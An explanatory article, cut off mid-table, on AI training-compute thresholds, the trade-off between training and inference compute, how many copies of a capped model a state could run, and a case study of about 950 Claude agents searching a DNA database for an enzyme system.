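# Limits on AI training runs and the risks of running permitted models at very large scale

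## What a limit on training runs covers, and how many copies it leaves free

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is a long computation that adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to produce text or actions is called inference. Lawmakers, treaty drafters and AI companies have proposed limits on training. Most often these are a threshold or ceiling on the amount of computing, because for years the models that took the most computing to train were also the most capable. Such a limit restricts how much computing can be used to train one model, but not how many chips then run it, for whom or for what work. A state with large data centres could run millions of copies of a permitted model.

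The amount of computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Processing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of computing to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and analysts now count mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents.

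A government or a treaty can limit AI computing in several ways. A run cap limits the total FLOP used to train one model. A holdings cap limits how many AI chips a state, or the companies and agencies within it, may have. A speed cap limits the FLOP/s of one AI system or cluster, and a use cap limits how much computing may go to a named purpose, such as research that makes AI more capable.

Most of the law and debate so far concerns training runs. Every cap on training runs leaves a stock of permitted models, which were trained below the cap or before it took effect. Some of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. A later agreement cannot withdraw those models from circulation. A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of text or actions. A training run usually occupies one supercomputer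 for weeks or months, but the copies that serve a model's users can run on separate machines in different places.

### Thresholds in law

Developers may cross the two legal thresholds that come up most often, but doing so gives them obligations to the authorities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes the European threshold. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office.

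| Instrument | Threshold | What the developer then owes | Status | Does the amount of inference count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP of training | Notice to the government, test results, security of the parameters | Revoked in January 2025 | No |

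*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed these regimes and Britain's voluntary code in September 2026 and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. That is correct for the amount of inference a model's owner runs, but the line between training and inference is less clear than the table suggests. The EU's count is cumulative and includes the computing a developer spends before release on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, which is a form of inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training then favours the successful ones, also consists largely of running the model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing a deployed model's parameters. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main pretraining run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and was impractical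 to keep re-measuring.

Under the Act, the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its reach, which is roughly how many users it has in Europe. Reach comes closer to measuring inference than anything else in the law, but a ministry that runs an open-weight model for its own purposes has no customers to count, and the Act exempts military and national-security uses regardless.

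The Executive Order covered a little more than its place in the table suggests. Heim and Koessler point out that it required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever model they ran, and that such hardware can be used for inference as well as training. The threshold was 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster. The rule only required reporting, and it ended when the Order did.

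The American threshold has become a less reliable way to identify the strongest models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These include models that advanced the frontier, and the Order's training threshold would have missed them if the Order had still been in force. Several draft treaties would also count training compute, but they would use it to set an actual cap, at much lower levels.

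### Limits on how able a model may be

If FLOP is a poor stand-in for ability, a regulator might try to limit ability directly. OpenAI's leaders proposed something close to this in late November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the technical case as the company's chief scientist. His yardstick is perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

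loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), for a text of T tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki proposed "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached some concrete milestone.

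On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the plan's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. The post does not specify a number for the first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

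Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss is a weak basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and teaches it much of what it can do in science and programming. He also argues that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the extra time to find better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites data from the exchange showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

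The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models look better per token than they would in a fair comparison. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would still be worth having, though less so than other ways of slowing down. They also think a lab could game the measure, for example with a model that does without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its rivals but be almost as useful.

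In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity but different dates. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, this rough estimate implies that a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

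This dispute is about how to measure one model. Even if the labs agreed on a perfect measure, it would describe the model's parameters, which do not change when somebody loads them onto another ten thousand chips. A model just under the limit has the same perplexity, and the same result on every other test of a single instance, whether one copy is running or ten million. A limit on ability therefore has the same gap as a limit on training FLOP. Closing it would take some rule about the number of copies, which Altman and Brockman's measure does not include.

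### How many copies

The size of the gap follows from two rules of thumb. For each token a model processes, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. ("Active" because many current models send each token through only some of their parameters.) During training, a second calculation runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and it costs about twice as much as the first. With N active parameters and D training tokens:

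training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

The 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose first author was the same Jared Kaplan, brought the training rule into common use.

Training a model with 10 billion active parameters (N = 10^10) on about 17 trillion tokens (D = 1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^10 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Chips run below their peak speed in practice. At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. About 325 H100s, a small cluster by 2026 standards, could therefore finish the run in that time.

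If the owner runs a million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, one copy needs 2 × 10^10 × 50 = 10^12 FLOP/s and all of them need 10^18. Utilisation is lower in inference than in training, for reasons explained below. At 10% utilisation, each H100 supplies about 10^14 useful FLOP/s, so the million copies need about 10,000 chips. They use 10^24 FLOP, as much as the whole training run, in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. In a year they use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the threshold at which the EU's duties begin, but none of this compute counts towards the threshold unless the output is used to train another model.

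A model with ten times the active parameters gives two different answers, depending on whether the cap grows with it.

| | Example model | Ten times the parameters, same data | Ten times the parameters, same training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Training tokens | 1.67 × 10^13 | 1.67 × 10^13 | 1.67 × 10^12 |
| Training FLOP | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| H100s to train it in 90 days | 325 | 3,250 | 325 |
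| H100s to run a million copies | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Time for those copies to use as much as the training run | 12 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Copies that the training chips could run | 32,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |

The middle column stays at 12 days because the model's size, N, cancels out. Training takes 6ND operations and producing each token takes 2N, so the copies match the training run's compute once they have together produced 3D tokens, three times as many as the model trained on. The number of chips still depends heavily on the model's size.

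The models in the outer columns both fit under a run cap of 10^24 FLOP. The larger one trains on about 17 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The smaller one trains on a hundred times that ratio, which makes it slightly less capable, but it needs only a tenth as much compute to run. A state that wanted to run as many copies as possible would choose the smaller model. A run cap allows that choice and, if anything, makes it more appealing, because the cap rules out larger training runs, the other way to get more out of the state's chips.

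### What the arithmetic leaves out

Memory is the largest omission. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from its memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, the example model fills 10 GB. An H100 can read that about 335 times a second, so a single copy running alone would produce about 335 tokens a second and use less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators use more of that capacity by batching, in which the chip fetches the parameters once and advances many copies by one token each. The 10% in the example assumes about 100 copies on every chip.

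Each of those copies also needs its own memory for the text it has read and written so far. In a typical small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, this comes to about 130 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which 70 GB remain once the parameters are loaded, so 100 copies can hold at most about 5,000 tokens each, or a dozen pages. That is enough for a chat, but an agent working through a large body of code may carry 100,000 tokens, which take up 13 GB, and then only five copies fit on a chip. A million such agents would need about 200,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Long contexts also add arithmetic that the 2N rule ignores, because the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. At 100,000 tokens, this roughly quadruples the FLOP per token for a model of that shape. Newer designs need less memory per token. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese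 developer, use about half as much as Llama 3 8B, although they have many times more parameters.

Idle time can raise or lower the number of chips needed. Demand falls at night, so a commercial operator needs more chips than the average load implies. But an agent spends part of its running time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load, and a chip can serve another user during that time.

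DeepSeek has also released figures that can be used to check the rule against practice. Its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) covers one day's operation of two models that each have 37 billion active parameters. An average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same 16-bit speed, produced 168 billion tokens of output in 24 hours, or roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip. At 2N FLOP per token, that is 8% of the chip's 16-bit peak, not counting the work the same chips did to read users' prompts. For a model of this size, the rule with 10% utilisation predicts 27 copies per chip at 50 tokens a second. The measured output is enough for 21 copies at that speed.

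So the estimate is somewhat generous but of the right order of magnitude. It holds for short contexts, since the average output token in DeepSeek's data came after about 5,000 tokens of context. Individual users also got only 20 to 22 tokens a second, and serving each at 50 would have meant smaller batches and a lower total. Even so, at the actual speed, about 90,000 streams were running at any moment on 1,800 chips. The training estimate is about as accurate. The company's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, which by the 6ND rule means 35% utilisation, compared with the 40% assumed in the example.

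Running a million copies of a small permitted model would take roughly 10,000 to 200,000 H100s, depending mostly on how much text each copy has to hold in its context. The old Executive Order required operators to report clusters above about 100,000 H100s. An operator just under that threshold could have run nearly ten million short-context copies of the example model at one site without reporting the cluster.

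### More copies, or more computing per answer

An owner can also use the same chips to produce fewer but better answers. In the example, 10^18 FLOP/s produces 50 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If the model reasons at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, an answer may take 100,000 tokens. The same chips then produce 500 answers a second, and the extra tokens improve those answers up to a point.

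A state can use extra chips to run more copies of a permitted model or to give the model more computing per answer. More copies can probe more networks, run more experiments and serve more customers at once, but each copy is only as capable as the people who set the cap expected. More computing per answer makes the model more capable than its training FLOP or perplexity implied, and the drafters chose that number as a proxy for what the model could do. An inspector who knows only how many chips a state has cannot tell how it is using them, and the state can switch from one use to the other in an afternoon by changing its software settings.

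## Whether more computing per answer makes up for a smaller training run

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, and training the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger and 5.49 × 10^23 for the smaller, a ratio of nine. Epoch's figure for the larger model may be high, because OpenAI's reported hours amount to only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the 40% utilisation assumed above. On either figure, a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run would have prohibited gpt-oss-120b but allowed gpt-oss-20b.

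Someone who has only the smaller model can still have it reason for longer before answering, since both models have a setting for this. The smaller model also uses less computing per token, because it has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger has 5.1 billion. If longer reasoning closed the whole gap between them, a cap on training runs would mostly shift computing from training to answering.

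### Ord's two routes past a threshold

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued early in 2025 that this could happen. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP and its owner uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute for each answer. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model is equivalent to one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or roughly 10^27. By the same rule, gpt-oss-20b would need about 23 times as many tokens per answer to match gpt-oss-120b.

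Few owners could afford to use 10,000 times the usual computing on every request. Ord expects the trouble to start with people who use far more computing on a handful of important tasks, perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount. For a small model, this costs little. At 2N FLOP per token, gpt-oss-20b needs 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP to write 100 million tokens instead of 1,000, which an H100 at 10% utilisation can do in two hours. That rate assumes short contexts and many streams at once, so the calculation fits thousands of parallel attempts better than one long chain of thought.

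Ord concedes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which extra inference doesn't help. But the labs were increasing the amount of inference that models could use before reaching it. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most when the answer can be checked, as with a proof or a program. The first version of Ord's paper says that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training thresholds, while the October revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that it could "potentially undermine" them. In the revision, Ord points out that heavily trained models benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still have had a lot of training.

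Ord's other route uses heavy inference to produce training data for a better model of about the same size. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a network that looked at a position and estimated which moves were good and who would win. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that consulted the network thousands of times and so played much better than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had picked, and the next round started from the improved network. Within 72 hours the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055, a professional's level, without it. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.)

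A language model could go through the same cycle by reasoning at length, keeping its best answers and training to give them without the long reasoning. Ord isn't sure this would work outside games, and noted in October 2025 that no lab had yet visibly succeeded with it.

A run cap restricts this route more because it ends in training, but how much depends on what the cap counts. Suppose that in each round gpt-oss-20b writes a trillion tokens and then trains on all of them. Writing takes 2N FLOP per token and training takes 6N, so a round takes 8 × 3.6 × 10^9 × 10^12, or about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. If the cap is 10^24 and counts everything cumulatively, the developer has to stop after 15 rounds. If each round counts as a new run, the developer can continue indefinitely. The EU's count is cumulative and includes the writing, but an inspector enforcing a cap on that basis would have to know which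 of a data centre's tokens will later become training data.

### The exchange rate in public benchmark results

Ord's first route is the easier one to test, because testing companies publish both scores and token counts. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested it in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla matched benchmark runs from the testing company Artificial Analysis to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, sorted the runs into bands by training FLOP and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The four benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

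Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% on GPQA Diamond using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million to reach the same score. These totals cover the whole benchmark, so they average about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question if a run asks each of the 198 questions once. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training by a factor of 10 requires increasing inference by a factor of about 10^1.4, or 25. But the token totals differ by a factor of only 14, or 10^1.16, and the study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

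The increase is even smaller when measured in FLOP rather than tokens. A model trained with ten times the computing, split in the usual proportions between parameters and training data, has about three times the parameters, so it uses about three times as many FLOP per token. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model therefore takes only four or five times as many FLOP.

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), written for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson had reached a similar rate. They estimated that a model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs one to two orders of magnitude more compute at inference to perform as well. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use that work to identify the point beyond which more inference compute no longer makes up for less training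 compute.

| Estimate | Extra inference per answer | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb, in the example above | 10,000× | about 630× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25× | 10× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the GPQA token counts | 14× | 10× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100× to 1,000×, then a plateau | about 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

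The estimates roughly agree on the rate but differ on how far it extends. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right, Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 is possible only in mathematics and coding. On most other tasks, the gain would stop at around 10^26, still a hundred times the cap.

Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every half-year of releases. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores peaked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the curves join up different models and so don't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. A model may also write a great deal because the question is hard for it, and scores cannot go above 100%, which flattens any curve near the top. Ruiloba Portilla describes part of the analysis as naive and notes that most training figures for closed models are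 estimates, that the benchmarks lean towards science and checkable answers, and that the data leave out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a filter picks one. Models reached the very large multiples in the last row of the table through repeated sampling.

The gpt-oss pair is a cleaner comparison because the same developer released both models on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain was calculated from only two points, low and high reasoning effort.

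Ruiloba Portilla's text contradicts itself about what the pattern means. The summary says that smaller models benefit more from extra tokens on easier tasks. The policy section says that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", but adds that smaller models struggle there. If they struggle, extra inference is a poor substitute for training on hard tasks, so the slopes support the summary. That would help a cap on training runs work, because the tasks that most worry its drafters are hard. However, each line has only two points, which is limited evidence for this conclusion.

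### Agents that work for millions of tokens

Most of these benchmarks consist of self-contained questions. Agents work with tools over many steps and can use far more computing. The 2026 results conflict on whether agents' performance levels off as computing increases.

In some tests, more computing per answer improved accuracy only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks and made the agents keep working until their history reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose for a while and then levelled off or dropped, and agents got some tasks wrong that they had solved with a shorter history. When the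 agents made four parallel attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rose by about half, but the agents often failed to pick out the correct attempt.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result on hacking. Its March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

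AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) later tested more kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering by about 25%. The best models' time horizon on cyber tasks (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its normal budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

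That accounts for much of the conflict, since Li and colleagues' agents had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The age of the models probably matters too. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, and the models Li and colleagues tested were mostly from 2025. A cap on training runs also permits models that nobody has trained yet, so a plateau in today's small models does not reliably predict what a permitted model will do in two years.

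Even a rising curve can mean that a long session is wasteful. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared four agents with the simplest alternative, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best attempt. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. The odds that the first side wins are therefore n to m, which on the Elo scale is a lead of:

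400 × log10(n/m)

Fresh attempts gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing. On fourteen open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens each, several of the four agents improved faster than this at first, but by the largest budgets all four were, on average, improving more slowly than this. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. Elo measures how often one result beats another, not by how much, so some of these gains may be tiny. Past a certain session length, extra computing on a checkable problem is best used to run another copy of the model in parallel.

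### Counting inference towards the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos treat heavy inference as a legal loophole. A developer could train a model below the EU's compute threshold, run it with enough inference to match the performance of a model above the threshold, and avoid the extra duties. They propose converting any inference compute beyond the "compute-optimal" amount into equivalent training compute and adding it to the model's training total.

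In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a compute-optimal level of about 10^11 FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10^15. They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude more training compute. The model then counts as a 10^26 FLOP model, which is above the EU's threshold.

The baseline is a bigger problem than the slip. A model trained on 10^24 FLOP with the usual ratio of parameters to data has roughly 10^11 parameters, so 10^11 FLOP isn't enough to generate one token. The 10^15 FLOP in the example is enough for about 5,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model's answer. By this method, a typical long answer would take the model over the threshold, and a short one might not. Ord objects to rules of this kind because training thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold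 that includes inference depends on how someone is using the model at the time.

The alternative is to test models with large computing budgets. *The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, recommends this because safety tests at a fixed budget can miss abilities that appear only with longer reasoning. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Such tests help a regulator decide which duties a model's developer owes, but they don't prevent a state from running a permitted model with a larger budget than any tested.

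### What the cap limits

A cap on training runs still limits what a single copy of a model can do. If the estimates above are right, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can reach about the level of a 10^26 model on most tasks by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute. The limit is much looser in mathematics, programming and probably hacking, and AISI hasn't found where it lies. The comparison holds only between models trained at about the same time, because each year's training methods get more ability out of the same 10^24 FLOP.

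Using more computing per answer reduces the number of copies that can run at once. The 10,000 H100s that could run a million short-context copies of the example model could run 40,000 copies with 25 times the computing per answer, or 100 copies with 10,000 times. The owner will be able to run more copies over time, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in reply to Ord.

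The run cap still doesn't limit how many chips a state has. In Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output. At 25 times the computing per answer, a state with 1,000 H100s could run 4,000 copies of the example model and a state with 100,000 could run 400,000, and both would comply with the same run cap.

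## Automated research: the search by 950 Claude agents for a new enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that nobody had described in print. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". All the agents ran the same finished model, so the search needed no new training run.

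### What the agents found

The scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents ran Claude Mythos 5 and worked through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours without human intervention, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside it and filed 19 reports for people to read.

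The discovery began in a side investigation, when one agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The family occurs in jumbo phages, which are very large viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and an array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, lie beside the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the array stores the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target.

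ART's function is unknown, and Anthropic still described it that way when it revised its post on 28 October. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and there is no evidence that the system edits genes.

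### Mestre's objection

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had studied them for four years without publishing. The team had also shared unpublished results with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those results. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

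According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Outsiders cannot compare the two results until the Copenhagen team publishes.

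### What the copies did and what people did

People chose the enzyme family and the database, and they chose well. Yoon and colleagues explain that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded beside them, so the scientists knew that the DNA around these enzymes' genes was worth searching. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out to CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. People also did more after the search ended. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report as saying that in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

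The number of copies accounts for the speed and breadth of the search. The 949 sessions used 215.6 million tokens between them. A single copy producing 50 tokens a second would have needed 50 days for that many. More sessions also gave the agents more chances to get lucky. If each session has a probability p of noticing something odd, the probability that at least one of n sessions does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

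With p at one in a thousand, ten sessions would succeed about 1% of the time and 949 sessions about 61% of the time. (The one in a thousand is only an illustration.)

Recognising the repeats required a capable model, however. Yoon and colleagues trace this ability to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, and a model without such signals might have missed the array no matter how many copies were run. To separate the effect of the number of sessions from the effects of the model and the brief, researchers would have to repeat the search with the same brief and far fewer sessions.

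The search used very little compute by the standards of a large data centre. If Mythos 5 has 10^12 active parameters, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and the token count covers everything the agents read and wrote, the 2N rule gives 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, 56 H100s could supply that in 21.5 hours, so a state with 100,000 H100s could run about 1,800 such searches at once.

### Diminishing returns to more copies

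Those 1,800 searches would not find 1,800 times as much, because many of them would cover the same ground. The dispute with Mestre is an example of such overlap, since two groups spent effort on one enzyme system, whichever of them saw it first. The standard way to model this is:

effective effort = copies^λ

The economist Charles Jones put a term of this kind into a model of human research in 1995. Its exponent, λ, is 1 if no work overlaps and 0 if every extra researcher only repeats what the others do. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many copies gives 100^0.5 = 10 times the effective effort.

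| λ | Effort from 100 times the copies | Effort from 10,000 times the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4× | 16× |
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.7 | 25× | 630× |
| 1 | 100× | 10,000× |

The right value of λ depends on the work, and estimates for AI agents are still mostly guesswork. A coordinator can give each copy its own part of a database, which keeps λ close to 1 until there are no unread parts left. When each step depends on the last, extra copies have to wait or guess. Copies of one model may also overlap more than people do, because they share the same parameters and tend to have the same first idea, but they can read one another's notes in seconds.

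Running a copy faster avoids the problem of duplicated work. A copy that runs ten times as fast does ten times the work, and it can build on its own earlier results. Routine services also mostly avoid duplication, since a million copies answering a million customers rarely do the same job twice.

### Experiments as a second bottleneck

Ideas also have to be tested, which in biology usually requires a laboratory. The enzyme search produced 19 reports, and laboratory testing was already the limit. At the same rate, 1,800 searches would produce about 34,000 reports. Some of Anthropic's critics think the discovery happens in the testing. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, cites a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what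 it does.

Some biology experiments run partly on chips. Anthropic allowed the project described in *Claude accelerates protein design* up to 12,500 H100-hours over two days for specialised protein-design software. That equals about 260 H100s running continuously, several times what the enzyme search would have needed on the assumption above.

AI research doesn't need a wet laboratory. A typical experiment trains a small model with a changed method and measures whether the result improves, so chips used for experiments can't also run the AI copies that design them. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of its released models.

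How far could a state speed up AI research by adding researchers but no chips for experiments? Economists often use this formula for two inputs that partly replace each other:

progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing for experiments, L is effective research effort and a is the weight on experiments. The lower ρ is, the worse one input substitutes for the other. With equal weights (a = 0.5), K fixed and everything starting at 1, the formula gives:

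| ρ | Progress with 10 times the effort | Progress with unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× |
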